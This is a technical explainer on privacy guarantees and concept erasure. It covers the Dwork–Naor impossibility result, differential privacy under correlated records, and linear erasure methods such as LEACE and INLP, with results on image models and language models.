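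However, side information doesn't raise the limit on maximal leakage. A release with k possible outputs still multiplies a reader's chance of guessing anything by at most k, because someone without the release could pick one of the k outputs at random and match the real one one time in k. In the two-vote example, the chance rises from 50% to 100%, the most that two outputs allow. To fully expose a 20-bit secret that the reader could otherwise only guess blindly, a release needs over a million possible outputs.

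### Dalenius's goal

In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed that a statistical database should not let anyone learn something about a person that they couldn't have learned without it. *Differential Privacy* (Dwork, 2006) contained the first proof that no useful database can meet this standard in general, and *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases* (Dwork and Naor, 2010) extended the proof.

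They illustrate the problem with a parable. Suppose a person's exact height is a secret, and a database gives the average heights of women of different nationalities. A reader has heard that Terry Gross, an American radio presenter, is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. This hint reveals little by itself, but together with the database it reveals Gross's exact height, even if the database has no record of her.

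### The theorem

Dwork and Naor turn the parable into a theorem about useful releases in general. They suppose that everyone knows the probability distribution the database is drawn from. They represent usefulness as a "utility vector" w, a string of bits that the release lets an analyst work out, such as the binary digits of the counts in a table. A secret y is a string of ℓ bits, and a reader breaches privacy by producing it.

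The theorem needs three assumptions. The utility vector w must be hard to predict, with a min-entropy of at least 3ℓ + m bits for some margin m, so that no value of w has a probability above 2^−(3ℓ+m). The database must contain a secret of length ℓ with probability at least 1 − γ. And a reader who has the release but no side information must have at most a small chance μ of finding a secret, since otherwise the release would fail to protect secrets even without side information.

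Under these assumptions, some piece of side information is almost useless alone but exposes the secret when combined with the release. A reader with both succeeds with probability at least 1 − γ, while a reader with only the side information succeeds with probability at most μ + η + 2^−ℓ, where η is a small error from one step of the construction.

The proof uses a one-time pad, which extends Shannon's cipher for "yes" and "no" to longer messages. If r is a string of ℓ random bits, then y XOR r, computed bit by bit, is equally likely to be any ℓ-bit string, whatever y is. Normally the sender and recipient have to share r in advance. Dwork and Naor instead derive r from the useful answers, which everyone with access to the release can work out.

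The raw answers can't serve as a key because some values are more likely than others. A randomness extractor fixes this. It takes w and a random seed s and produces ℓ bits, r, that are within η of uniform even for someone who knows s. The side information consists of s and y XOR r, which look random to anyone without the release. Someone who also has the release can compute w, then r, and then y.

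For a one-bit secret, the hint can be an ordinary sentence. Suppose a hospital publishes a table of counts, and the secret is whether Bob has diabetes. The seed picks some cells of the table at random, and r records whether their counts add up to an odd number. The hint might be: "The counts in cells 3, 8, 11 and 17 add up to an odd number if Bob has diabetes and an even number if he doesn't." The hint is useless to someone who can't predict the counts, but anyone with the table can use it to find out whether Bob has diabetes.

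The theorem requires 3ℓ bits instead of ℓ because the secret y may be related to the answers, in which case knowing y makes w easier to predict. Suppose that, with probability above 2^−ℓ, knowing y left fewer than ℓ + m bits of min-entropy in w. Someone could then guess y at random, with a 2^−ℓ chance of being right, and name the most likely w given that guess. Their chance of naming w correctly would exceed 2^−ℓ · 2^−ℓ · 2^−(ℓ+m) = 2^−(3ℓ+m), which the first assumption rules out.

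These requirements are modest. With the standard extractors that Dwork and Naor cite, a margin of 2 · log₂(1/η) is enough. For a 20-bit secret and an error of about one in a million, the answers need 100 bits of min-entropy, which a table with a few dozen unpredictable counts could easily have.

### Noisy answers

Adding noise to the answers makes the attack harder but doesn't necessarily prevent it. Whoever prepares the hint can't know exactly which noisy answers the reader will see, and an ordinary extractor may produce a completely different key if a single answer changes. A fuzzy extractor adds a string p to the hint that lets the reader correct the differences and recover the same key.

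One way to build a fuzzy extractor is to use an error-correcting code. A simple code writes a key bit five times, as 00000 or 11111. Suppose the key bit is 1, the release contains five yes-or-no answers, and noise changes at most one of them.

| | Bits |
|---|---|
| Noisy answers used to prepare the hint | 1 0 1 1 0 |
| Key bit, written five times | 1 1 1 1 1 |
| String p in the hint (XOR of the two rows above) | 0 1 0 0 1 |
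| Noisy answers the reader sees | 1 0 0 1 0 |
| XOR of p and the reader's answers | 1 1 0 1 1 |

Most of the bits in the last row are 1, so the reader concludes that the key bit is 1. Two noisy versions of the same answers differ in at most two places, and a majority vote among five bits is still correct with two errors. Someone without the release can't tell whether the answers were 10110 and the key was 1, or the answers were 01001 and the key was 0.

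However, p reveals something about the answers, such as that the first and third are the same, and this alone might expose a secret. Dwork and Naor avoid this by having whoever prepares the hint run the release rule privately and calculate p from the noisy answers instead of the true ones. Anything p reveals then comes from a release that the theorem already assumes is safe. This requires the noisy answers to have a min-entropy of at least 3ℓ plus the length of p, so a real attack needs a code with less redundancy than fivefold repetition.

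### Does the hint have to be contrived?

Dwork and Naor concede that the reader in their proof is "arguably contrived". Whoever prepares the hint must know both the secret and roughly what the release will contain, and the hint already includes the secret in encrypted form. They conclude that a useful release can't prevent all disclosures to readers with side information, because "the obstacle is usefulness itself". They do not conclude that publishers should give up on limiting disclosure.

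Assuming that readers have limited computing power doesn't help either, because the hint is easy to prepare and use if the secret is easy to find in the database. Encryption avoids the problem because an eavesdropper has no key. Someone who knows the message still can't predict what the eavesdropper will see, and so can't use it to pass on a secret. But readers must learn something from a useful database, and anyone who knows the data can predict much of what they will learn.

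Side information can arise in everyday life without a helper. *On the 'Semantics' of Differential Privacy* (Kasiviswanathan and Smith, 2008) describes a health insurer that learns from a clinical study how smoking is related to lung disease and then raises premiums for smokers. If the insurer knows that Alice smokes, the study changes its beliefs about her health, whether or not she took part.

### Differential privacy

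Alice could not have avoided the higher premium by staying out of the study. Dwork and McSherry therefore proposed a different promise, which is that taking part makes little difference to what the release reveals. A random release rule M satisfies ε-differential privacy if

P(M(x) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(x′) ∈ S)

for every set S of possible outputs and every two databases x and x′ that differ in one person's record. Such databases are called neighbours. Some definitions let neighbours differ by changing a record, others by adding or removing one. Changing a record amounts to removing one and adding another, so switching between the definitions at most doubles ε.

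The definition resembles the one for local differential privacy, but it compares only neighbouring databases and lets a trusted publisher see everyone's true answers. This makes much greater accuracy possible. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 people have used an illegal drug, as in the earlier survey, and the publisher adds a random whole number to the true count:

| Error in the published count | 0 | +1 or −1 | +2 or −2 | +3 or −3 | More |
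|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 50% | 33.3% | 11.1% | 3.7% | 1.9% |

Each further step from zero makes an error one third as likely. Changing one person's answer moves the true count by at most 1, so it changes the probability of any published count by at most a factor of 3. That factor is the same e^ε as in the spinner survey, but the standard error is about 1.2 people instead of 27.

Differential privacy neither implies nor follows from perfect hiding of each record. The two-vote release is independent of each vote, but it fails differential privacy for every finite ε, because changing one vote turns "agree" from certain to impossible. The noisy count depends slightly on every record, but it reveals little about any one of them even to a reader who knows all the others.

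### What holds under any side information

Kasiviswanathan and Smith state precisely what it means for differential privacy to hold whatever a reader already knows. They let the reader start with any beliefs about the database, including beliefs about how its records are related. They then compare what the reader concludes from the actual release with what the reader would conclude if the publisher had first replaced Alice's record with a fixed default value.

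By Bayes' rule, the reader multiplies the prior probability of each possible database by the probability that it would produce the observed output, then divides by the total. Replacing Alice's record changes each product, and therefore the total, by at most a factor of e^ε, so the reader's final probability for any database changes by at most a factor of e^(2ε). Kasiviswanathan and Smith prove that the replacement changes the reader's final probability for any statement about the data, including any statement about Alice, by at most e^ε − 1. For ε = 0.1, this is about 10.5 percentage points. An earlier paper, *Composition Attacks and Auxiliary Information in Data Privacy* (2008), states the same result.

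It matters that the definition limits the ratio of two probabilities, not their difference. Suppose a publisher picks one of n people at random and publishes that person's full record. This always exposes someone completely, yet changing one record changes the probability of any set of outputs by at most 1/n, which is small when n is large. Limiting the difference to much less than 1/n would prevent this, but then even two databases with no records in common would produce similar outputs, so the release would be useless. Kasiviswanathan and Smith point out that a definition based on mutual information would also permit this procedure.

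Many systems use a relaxed version of differential privacy, which adds a small number δ to the right-hand side of the inequality. The lottery satisfies this version with δ = 1/n, so δ has to be much smaller than 1/n. Kasiviswanathan and Smith find that the relaxed guarantee is meaningful when δ is below about ε²/n. For a million people and ε = 0.1, that threshold is one in 100 million.

### What stays exposed

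Differential privacy is designed to let people learn facts about the population, along with whatever those facts imply about individuals. It would not spare Alice the higher premium or protect Terry Gross's height. Suppose the database contains 10,000 Lithuanian women and possible heights span 100 cm. One woman can then change the average by at most 0.01 cm. With ε = 0.1, the usual method adds noise with a standard deviation of about 0.14 cm, so someone who has the hint can still work out Gross's height to within a few millimetres.

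Statistical agencies make a similar distinction. In *Towards a Principled Framework for Disclosure Avoidance*, a paper largely by US Census Bureau staff, Hawes, Brassell and colleagues (2025) note that 90% of Maine's population was non-Hispanic White in the 2020 census, so anyone can guess this about a random resident with 90% certainty. They count an inference as a disclosure risk only if it uses information leaked from the person's own record, so they don't count this guess. They think it is usually a matter of judgment how much certainty is too much.

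### Why it can't hide a property of the whole database

If two databases differ in c records, changing one record at a time turns the first into the second. Each change alters the probability of an output by at most a factor of e^ε, so all c changes alter it by at most a factor of e^(cε). This property, called group privacy, offers some protection to a couple or a small family but hardly any to large groups. Dwork and Naor regard this as unavoidable, since the release is meant to disclose information about large groups.

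Suppose a hospital with 1,000 patients wants to conceal an outbreak that has raised the number of infections from 100 to 200. If it publishes a noisy count that satisfies differential privacy with e^ε = 3, the count still reveals the outbreak. Changing one patient's record can change the probability of any published count by at most a factor of 3, but the outbreak changes 100 records, so the bound becomes 3¹⁰⁰, which is too loose to hide the outbreak.

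To hide every property of the database, the publisher would have to apply the factor of 3 to every pair of databases, not just neighbours. *Privacy Structure and Blackwell Frontier* (2025) describes the two requirements as graphs that link databases readers must not be able to tell apart. Differential privacy links only neighbours, while the stricter requirement links every pair.

The stricter requirement is local differential privacy with the whole database as X. Even a reader who knows that either everybody or nobody is infected, and thinks both equally likely, can't become more than 75% sure which is true. In a hospital with 1,000 patients, the same kind of noise as before must have a standard deviation of about 1,290 patients.

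A publisher who wants to hide one specific property of the database, such as whether an outbreak has occurred, can still look for a release that is independent of that property. But a reader with side information, such as other published statistics that correlate with outbreaks, may be able to combine it with the release to infer whether one has occurred.

### Correlated records

One person's secret can affect many records. Tschantz, Sen and Datta (2019), in *Differential Privacy as a Causal Property*, imagine that Ada and her son Byron join a survey about a genetic disease. In the simplest case, either both have the disease or neither does, so Ada's status affects two records. If the publisher releases a noisy count with e^ε = 3, the count can change the odds that Ada is ill by a factor of up to 9. With ten such relatives in the survey, the factor could be as high as 59,049. If Ada withdraws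 but Byron stays, the release can still change the odds about her by a factor of 3.

Wu, Xia and He (2017), in *Information Theory of Data Privacy*, show that if all n records can depend on each other, an ε-differentially private release may reveal nearly as much about one person as the group bound allows for the whole database, which is nε. Their example is an elderly man whose 100 descendants all contribute their genomes. *Differential Privacy and Publicly Known Constraints* describes a related objection, that publicly known facts about the data set undermine the protection.

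Kifer and Machanavajjhala concluded in 2011 that there is "no free lunch" in data privacy. In Saeidian and colleagues' summary, guaranteeing privacy under every possible distribution of the data severely limits how useful a release can be. To see why, suppose a release lets readers reliably tell two databases apart, and Bob is ill in one and healthy in the other. A reader who believes that only these two databases are possible will learn whether Bob is ill. Protecting him against every such reader means hiding which database is the real one, for every pair that differs on whether he is ill, and this results in the nearly useless release described in the previous section.

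Dwork and Naor assume that everyone knows a single fixed distribution, then add a hint that is harmless by itself. Kifer and Machanavajjhala need no hint, but they allow the records to be related in any way, however improbable.

### Does differential privacy assume independence?

Researchers disagree about whether correlated records reveal a flaw in differential privacy. In *Differential Privacy is Vulnerable to Correlated Data*, Mittal describes an attack on data from Gowalla, a social network on which people shared their locations. The attack combined differentially private answers with friendships between users to infer where people had been. Mittal argues that differential privacy implicitly assumes independent records, and proposes a version that adds more noise when records are correlated. Choosing how much noise to add requires knowing how strong the correlations are, and underestimating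 them weakens the guarantee.

Frank McSherry, one of the inventors of differential privacy, objected in the comments that differential privacy makes no such assumption. It protects the data each person contributes, but not all information about them. McSherry also questioned whether people have a right to suppress a relative's genome to keep their own genome secret. Mittal replied that engineers apply differential privacy without considering this distinction, so users may not get the protection they expect.

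McSherry is right about the mathematics, since the definition doesn't involve a distribution of the data. But Mittal's practical concern remains, because someone with many relatives in a genetic database may care little whether their own record or a relative's exposed them.

Tschantz and colleagues trace the disagreement to the difference between correlation and causation. If Ada's record reads "ill", Byron's is more likely to read "ill" too, so the output can be strongly correlated with her record. But if an experimenter changes Ada's record without changing her genes, Byron's record stays the same, and the probability of any output changes by at most a factor of e^ε. They prove that limiting the effect of such a change, for every possible distribution of the data, is equivalent to differential privacy. Differential privacy implies the corresponding limit on correlation only under a further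 assumption, such as independent records.

The experimenter has to change the record, not the disease. Changing Ada's genes before Byron's birth could also change his record, so the effect on the release could be as large as 2ε instead of ε. When ε is zero, changing the records has no effect on the output, a property called noninterference.

### Can one still compare beliefs before and after?

Differential privacy compares two releases, one with Alice's record and one without. Dalenius wanted to compare what readers know before and after a single release. Saeidian and colleagues argue that Dalenius's comparison is still possible if the publisher uses pointwise maximal leakage and protects only facts that are hard to guess. In their view, the average height of Lithuanian women is not a secret, because anyone who knows the distribution of heights can predict the average of a large sample. They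 also don't consider it a privacy breach if a reader uses that average to work out Terry Gross's height. They treat the insurer's conclusions about smokers the same way.

A fact counts as disclosed here only if some output makes a reader completely certain of it. If the pointwise leakage is at most ε under the true distribution, no fact with a min-entropy above ε is disclosed, even to readers with mistaken beliefs about the probabilities. But this is a weak standard, since a reader may become 99.99% sure of a fact without it counting as disclosed. The theorem also covers only readers who haven't ruled out any value of X that is actually possible. A reader who knows W in the two-vote example has already ruled out half of the values, so the theorem doesn't apply.

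### Limiting what readers know

Another way to recover something like Dalenius's goal is to assume that no reader knows too much. Wu and colleagues assume that every reader has at least b bits of uncertainty about the database, and limit what the release can then reveal about any individual. They argue that this is realistic for large data sets. For example, Netflix released 100,480,507 film ratings for a competition, and outside sources such as IMDb overlap with only a small part of them.

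A dangerous hint can be very short. The sentence about Bob's diabetes removes at most one bit of uncertainty about the hospital's database on average, so a reader who has it can still know almost nothing about the data. Assuming that readers are very uncertain therefore doesn't exclude those with the hint, unless the assumed uncertainty b is so close to the maximum that readers can know almost nothing. If b is lower, the release has to hide the property even from readers who have the hint, which usually requires more noise.

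Other definitions assume that readers know only part of the data and count their uncertainty about the rest as protection. *Lowering the cost of anonymization*, a doctoral thesis, finds that two such definitions have undesirable consequences when records are correlated, and develops a causal version to avoid them.

Even without correlations, weaker definitions may not gain much. Blanc, Pires and Pitassi (2025), in *Differential privacy from axioms*, consider rules that learn about a population from independent samples, and set four requirements for any measure of privacy:

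1. Reordering the records or relabelling their values must not make a rule less private.
2. A private rule must not reveal nearly the whole data set.
3. The privacy cost of many releases must grow more slowly than their number.
4. It must be possible to reduce the cost in proportion by collecting more data.

They prove that if a measure meets all four requirements, then for every rule that is private under it, there is a differentially private rule that can do the same tasks with a larger sample. If a rule's output depends heavily on which sample it receives, running many scrambled copies of the rule can reveal almost the entire sample, which the second requirement forbids. But the privacy loss from many releases grows slowly, and more data can reduce it, so every private rule must have an equivalent version that is safe to run this many times. That version's output therefore can't depend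 heavily on the sample.

The larger sample may be impractical. With the best growth rate known for the third requirement, it contains roughly n² records, so a rule that needed 1,000 people might need about a million. The theorem also doesn't cover several existing definitions, because they fail the third requirement. Under those definitions, the guaranteed limit on privacy loss from 100 releases is 100 times the limit for one, while under differential privacy it can be closer to ten times.

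## What is guaranteed if readers are limited, for example to linear methods?

Most concept-erasure methods guarantee guardedness, a weaker property than independence, which means that readers of a stated kind can't predict A from Z. These readers are usually linear, meaning that they multiply each coordinate of a vector by a fixed weight and add up the results. Guardedness is much easier to achieve than independence, but mutual information can't express it, because mutual information includes whatever any reader could extract.

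### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define a measure that depends on the reader. Choose a family V of prediction methods. After seeing z, each method gives a probability q(a|z) to every value of A, then pays a penalty of log₂(1/q) bits for the value that turns out to be true. Let H_V(A|Z) be the lowest average penalty that any method in V can achieve, and H_V(A) the lowest that a method in V can achieve while ignoring Z. The usable information, or V-information, is the difference:

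I_V(Z→A) = H_V(A) − H_V(A|Z).

Xu and colleagues require that V always lets a reader ignore Z, so the difference can't be negative. Usable information equals mutual information if V contains every possible method, and it is zero for every V if Z is independent of A. When V has limited complexity, usable information is also fairly easy to estimate, even for long vectors whose mutual information is hard to measure. The error typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of samples.

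Unlike mutual information, usable information can increase when someone processes the release. Encrypted text carries as much information about its subject as the plain text does, but a program that only analyses ordinary language can use almost none of it until someone decrypts the text. A guarantee against a restricted family of readers therefore covers only readers whose whole procedure, including any data preparation, stays within that family.

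### When linear readers learn nothing

*LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) derives the exact condition under which a release defeats linear readers. A linear reader computes a score b + w·z and pays a loss that is a convex function of the score, such as squared error or the log loss used in logistic regression. Whichever convex loss is used, no linear reader has a lower average loss than the best constant guess if and only if the mean of Z is the same for every value of A. Equivalently, every coordinate of Z has zero covariance with A.

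Suppose first that the means are equal. Because the loss is convex, the average loss over several scores is at least the loss at their average (Jensen's inequality). If we replace every vector in a group with the group's mean, a linear reader gives each member the group's average score, so its average loss can't rise. Since the groups share one mean, everyone then gets the same score, which amounts to a constant guess. Therefore, no linear reader can beat the best constant guess.

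Conversely, if A has two values and the means differ, some linear reader does better than the best constant guess under log loss. Adding a small weight to that guess, in the direction from one mean to the other, lowers the loss at an initial rate of p(1 − p) times the distance between the means, where p is one group's share of the population.

### The smallest change that works

Many rules make the means equal, including one that sets every vector to zero. Belrose and colleagues look for the affine rule (a linear map plus a constant) that changes the data least. For a property with two values, let d be the difference between the two group means, μ the overall mean and Σ the covariance matrix of X. If Σ is invertible, the rule is

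Z = X − d · s(X), where s(X) = dᵀΣ⁻¹(X − μ) / dᵀΣ⁻¹d.

Here s(X) is the best linear score for predicting A, scaled so that its group averages differ by 1. Subtracting d times this score removes the difference between the means. No affine rule that equalises the means has a smaller mean squared change, and this holds for ordinary distance and for any other distance that comes from an inner product. For a property with k values, the rule removes at most k − 1 directions.

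For example, let A and N be independent coin tosses with values +1 and −1, and let X be the pair (N, N + A). Only the second coordinate has a different mean when A = +1 than when A = −1. LEACE sets the second coordinate equal to the first, so the release is (N, N) and the mean squared change is 1. Setting the second coordinate to zero would also remove the difference in means, but the mean squared change would be 2. LEACE changes X less because it keeps the part of the second coordinate that is predictable from the first.

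This release hides A from every reader, but only because N happens to be independent of A.

### A reader that multiplies

Now suppose the release is one of four equally likely points, and A is the product of the coordinates.

| Z | A |
|---|---|
| (1, 1) | +1 |
| (−1, −1) | +1 |
| (1, −1) | −1 |
| (−1, 1) | −1 |

Both groups have the mean (0, 0), so LEACE would change nothing. Under log loss, the best linear reader always gives each value of A a probability of 50%, so the usable information for linear readers is zero. The mutual information is still 1 bit, and a reader that multiplies the two coordinates always predicts A correctly.

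A linear reader can still do better than chance here. If it answers "+1" when the coordinates add up to more than 1, and "−1" otherwise, it is right about three of the four points. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the share of wrong answers is not a convex loss. The sum of the coordinates has the same average in both groups, but it exceeds 1 for half of the first group and none of the second. *LEACE* lists "statistical parity" among the conditions equivalent to equal means, but there the term means that both groups have the same average score, and their rates of positive decisions can still differ.

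Real data show a similar gap between linear and other readers. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied LEACE to vectors that four image models had computed from photographs of faces, then trained readers to recognise attributes such as high cheekbones. It measured success by AUROC, the chance that a reader scores a random person with the attribute above a random person without it, so guessing gives 0.5. The averages over 85 pairs of attributes were as follows.

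| Reader | AUROC after LEACE |
|---|---|
| Linear, tested on the photographs used to fit LEACE | 0.50 |
| Linear, tested on new photographs | 0.54–0.55 |
| Small neural network, tested on new photographs | 0.86–0.90 |

The first row had to be 0.5, so it is not evidence of protection. The second row shows that even the linear guarantee holds only approximately on new data, because the publisher has to estimate the means from a sample. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) reports another comparison, in which a classifier's accuracy on the hidden attribute fell only from 88.0% to 84.5% after LEACE, but to about 54% after some trained nonlinear methods.

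### Hiding A overall and hiding it within each outcome

Requiring equal means can also make a release less useful to recipients who use linear methods. In the earlier loan example, 60% of group 1 and 20% of group 2 would repay. If a linear score averages 1 among people who would repay and 0 among those who wouldn't, in both groups, its overall average is 0.6 in group 1 and 0.2 in group 2, so the release doesn't guard the group against linear methods. To make the overall averages equal, the score must treat the groups differently among people with the same outcome.

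He and colleagues prove in general that if a two-valued property and a two-valued task are correlated, a release that still carries a linear signal about the task can't guard the property both overall and within each task outcome. This is the linear counterpart of the conflict between demographic parity and equalised odds.

They tested the consequences on chest X-rays, with a collapsed lung as the diagnosis to predict and a chest tube as the property to hide. About 88% of the images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of the others. LEACE reduced a linear classifier's AUROC for the diagnosis from 0.907 to 0.731, but a small neural network's fell only from 0.918 to 0.897. Someone who knew the diagnosis could still detect the tube with an AUROC of 0.771. When the researchers equalised the means only within each diagnosis, the linear classifier's AUROC recovered to 0.865,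 and the AUROC for detecting the tube stayed about the same, at 0.767. This version is not meant to hide what the diagnosis itself implies about the tube.

In *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025) construct a projection that removes the same directions as LEACE but preserves the covariance between the vectors and the task label. They also prove that this does not improve predictions for a recipient who retrains a linear model without regularisation (a penalty on large weights), because all projections that remove the same directions then lead to the same predictions. The choice of projection matters when the model that uses the vectors is already fixed, as it usually is inside a language model.

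### Can a later classifier leak what the release hides?

Suppose someone trains a linear classifier on a guarded release and publishes only its predicted labels. If the release hides A perfectly, these labels can't reveal A, by the data-processing inequality. Ravfogel and colleagues ask what happens when the release is guarded only against log-linear readers, which turn linear scores into probabilities, as logistic regression does.

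With two labels, by their theorem, the protection carries over against readers that draw a straight boundary through the data and state one fixed level of confidence on each side. Such a reader can only repeat the label, reverse it or ignore it. A similar reader could have done the same with the original vectors, so the label reveals nothing new.

The condition matters because LEACE's guarantee covers convex losses but not these readers. In the four-point example, a classifier that outputs "yes" when the coordinates add up to more than 1 has only two labels, and A is +1 whenever the output is "yes".

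Ravfogel and colleagues also give a version based on accuracy, for groups of equal size. If no linear reader can guess A with accuracy more than ε above 50%, the shares of the two groups that receive a "yes" can differ by at most 2ε. (They write 4ε because they add the differences for both labels.) If the best linear reader is right 52% of the time, the gap is at most 4 percentage points. In the four-point example, the best linear reader is right 75% of the time, so the bound is 50 points, which is exactly the gap the classifier above produces.

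More labels allow more leakage. Suppose a classifier gives four labels the scores z₁ + z₂, z₂ − z₁, −z₁ − z₂ and z₁ − z₂, and chooses the label with the highest score. The chosen label identifies the quadrant that contains the point. A is +1 for the first and third labels and −1 for the others, so a second linear classifier that sees only the label can always recover A. This is possible because choosing the highest score is a nonlinear step, even though each score is linear. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that the same leakage can happen whenever a set of straight boundaries divides the space into regions in which A is constant.

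They tested this on short biographies, using BERT, a language model, to convert them into vectors and then altering the vectors until linear readers could barely predict gender. A classifier with four to eight labels, trained to make its labels reveal gender, recovered it almost completely. Ordinary classifiers may reveal much less. When the researchers trained classifiers to distinguish pairs of professions, the labels revealed very little about gender. Still, a language model chooses among many thousands of tokens, so we can infer little about its output from the guarantee for two labels.

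### Linear erasure in a larger space

A natural response to the reader that multiplies is to add the product z₁z₂ to the list of coordinates and then erase linearly in the longer list. Making the means equal in the longer list defeats every reader that computes a weighted sum of its terms, including z₁z₂. Kernel methods extend this idea to very long or even infinite lists, because a kernel calculates inner products between the lists without writing them out.

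But the theorem still guarantees protection only against linear readers of the chosen list. Suppose Z has three coordinates, each independently +1 or −1 with equal probability, and A is the product of all three. Every coordinate, and every product of two coordinates, has the same mean whether A is +1 or −1. If the list stops at products of two coordinates, there is therefore nothing to erase, but a reader that multiplies all three coordinates always recovers A.

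In *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022) tried to remove gender from GloVe word vectors with five kernels and two combinations of them. Before the erasure, readers with any of the kernels identified gender with over 99% accuracy. Afterwards, readers with the same kernel and settings as the erasure averaged between 49% and 75%, depending on the kernel. A reader with a polynomial kernel but different settings still reached 98%, and a neural network with one hidden layer reached 97% whichever kernel the researchers had used for the erasure.

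If two groups of vectors have equal means in the Gaussian kernel's infinite list of features, their distributions must be identical, so no reader could tell the groups apart. However, erasing a direction from that list usually produces a list that no actual vector has. The researchers therefore trained a neural network to find vectors whose lists came close, but the exact guarantee doesn't hold for these approximations.

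### Removing whatever a probe finds

LEACE uses means and covariances to calculate which directions to remove. An older method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), trains a linear classifier, or "probe", to predict A, removes the direction the probe uses, and repeats until no probe succeeds. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that INLP can damage features unrelated to A, even under ideal conditions.

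Suppose each vector has one coordinate for a task and one for the property, and that these four points are equally likely.

| Task coordinate | Property coordinate | A | After one round of INLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | +1 | (0, 0) |
| −1 | 3 | +1 | (−2, 2) |
| −1 | −1 | −1 | (0, 0) |
| 1 | −3 | −1 | (2, −2) |

The sign of the property coordinate always gives A, so a probe doesn't need the task coordinate. But many probes use the boundary farthest from the nearest point, and logistic regression tends towards the same boundary after long training when the groups are separable. A boundary based on the property coordinate alone is 1 away from the nearest points. The sign of the sum of the two coordinates also always gives A, and its boundary is 1.41 away, so the probe uses both coordinates equally.

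Removing this direction makes the first and third points identical, although they differ on the task. A is still obvious for the other two points, so INLP continues, and the second round removes everything left. LEACE would do better on these data because the group means differ only in the property coordinate, so it would leave the task coordinate unchanged and hide A completely. If the first and third points were more common than the others, the means would differ in both coordinates, and LEACE, like INLP, would remove a mixture of the two.

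Kumar and colleagues prove that a probe will use task features to predict the property whenever those features also separate the groups among the points nearest to the ideal boundary. Their experiments began with classifiers trained not to use the property, so removing it should have had no effect. One classifier judged whether a sentence contradicts another, and the property was the presence of negation words such as "nobody". Whenever the task and the property were correlated, INLP eventually reduced this classifier to random guessing. It also reduced the accuracy of classifiers for two sets of tweets to below 60%.

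Stopping early can leave a classifier more dependent on the property than it was at the start. In an artificial data set where the task label and the property agreed 80% of the time, accuracy began to drop after several rounds. By then, changing the property in the text shifted the classifier's predicted probabilities by about 25 percentage points, more than at the start.

A common way to find out whether a model uses a concept is to remove the concept and see whether performance falls. These failures also undermine that test, because performance may fall when the method has removed something else.

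### Erasing a concept at every layer

INLP does so much damage that applying it to every layer of a language model reduces the output to gibberish. *LEACE* reports that 20 rounds of INLP removed 360 directions from BERT's vectors and still left some linear information about parts of speech. The LEACE method removed 17 directions and left no such information in the data used to fit it.

This allowed Belrose and colleagues to try "concept scrubbing". They fitted LEACE at a model's first layer, passed the altered vectors to the second layer, fitted it again there, and so on. They had to go in order because a change at one layer alters the vectors at all later ones. They removed parts of speech from seven models that were current in early 2023, and measured how many bits per byte of text each model then needed to predict what came next. More bits mean worse predictions. Four of the models gave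 these results:

| Model | Unchanged | Random directions removed | LEACE | Word frequencies alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 2.66 |

The researchers took this as strong evidence that language models rely on linearly encoded parts of speech. The random control supports this conclusion, since removing equally many arbitrary directions did almost no harm. But the two Pythia models in the table ended up worse than a rule that ignores context. Losing useful information can't explain that, so the altered vectors must have caused errors in the later layers. LEACE also removes anything else that lies along the same directions, and an earlier linear method called SAL did even more damage, raising LLaMA 7B to 3.24 bits. The increase in bits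 is therefore an unreliable measure of how much the models rely on parts of speech.

Later studies have tried narrower concepts, as the paper recommended. Kumon and Yanaka (2025), in *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization*, trained small models to translate sentences or convert them into logical formulas. They found parts of the models that handled one unfamiliar sentence structure with about 91% accuracy. Scrubbing either phrase boundaries or grammatical dependencies reduced that accuracy almost to zero, except when they scrubbed dependencies from the translation model. *On the Encoding of Gender in Transformer-based ASR Representations* (2024) applies the same procedure to speakers' gender in speech-recognition models.

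Elsewhere, erasure has had almost no effect on a model's performance. In *Where Do Multilingual Vision-Language Encoders Fail on Low-Resource Languages?* (2026), linear classifiers identified a text's language with at least 99% accuracy before LEACE was applied, and only at chance afterwards. But the models' ability to find the text matching an image changed by at most 1.5 percentage points, about as much as after removing random directions. A property can therefore be easy to read from a model's vectors even if it matters little to how the model uses them.

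LEACE is also used when nobody is trying to recover the property. *The Medium Is Not the Message* (2025) uses it to remove the language or source of documents from their vectors, so that a search matches them by content. German and French summaries of Swiss court cases formed two clusters before LEACE and one afterwards. But LEACE may not work fully on categories missing from the data used to fit it. In *Cross-Lingual Representation Alignment by Token-Level Optimal Transport in a Language-Agnostic Space* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B vectors for languages missing from that data still clustered somewhat by language after LEACE.

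All these studies alter a model after training. Belrose and colleagues also suggested scrubbing a concept throughout training, so that the model learns to work without it. They left open whether the model would instead learn to encode the concept nonlinearly, in a form that LEACE could not remove.

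## How close do trained erasure methods come, and can success be certified?

Some erasure methods aim to make the erased data independent of the property, so that no reader could recover it. Perfect erasure functions achieve this when the publisher knows the distribution of the data. A publisher who has only labelled examples can use them to train an erasure rule. After the best trained methods, the readers that researchers have tried do little better than chance. This is much weaker than a guarantee against every reader, because a sample of long vectors can look independent of a property that the vectors fully determine.

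### Training against an adversary, and the alternatives

An early approach, adversarial training, uses two neural networks. One produces the release, and the other, the adversary, is trained to predict A from it. Training adjusts the first network until the adversary fails. In 2018 Yanai Elazar and Yoav Goldberg found that fresh readers, trained on the finished release, could still recover attributes that the adversary could not. This can happen because the first network only has to make one adversary fail at its current stage of training, which it can do by encoding A in a form that this adversary hasn't learned to detect. Researchers now usually test erasure with fresh readers, as in all the results below.

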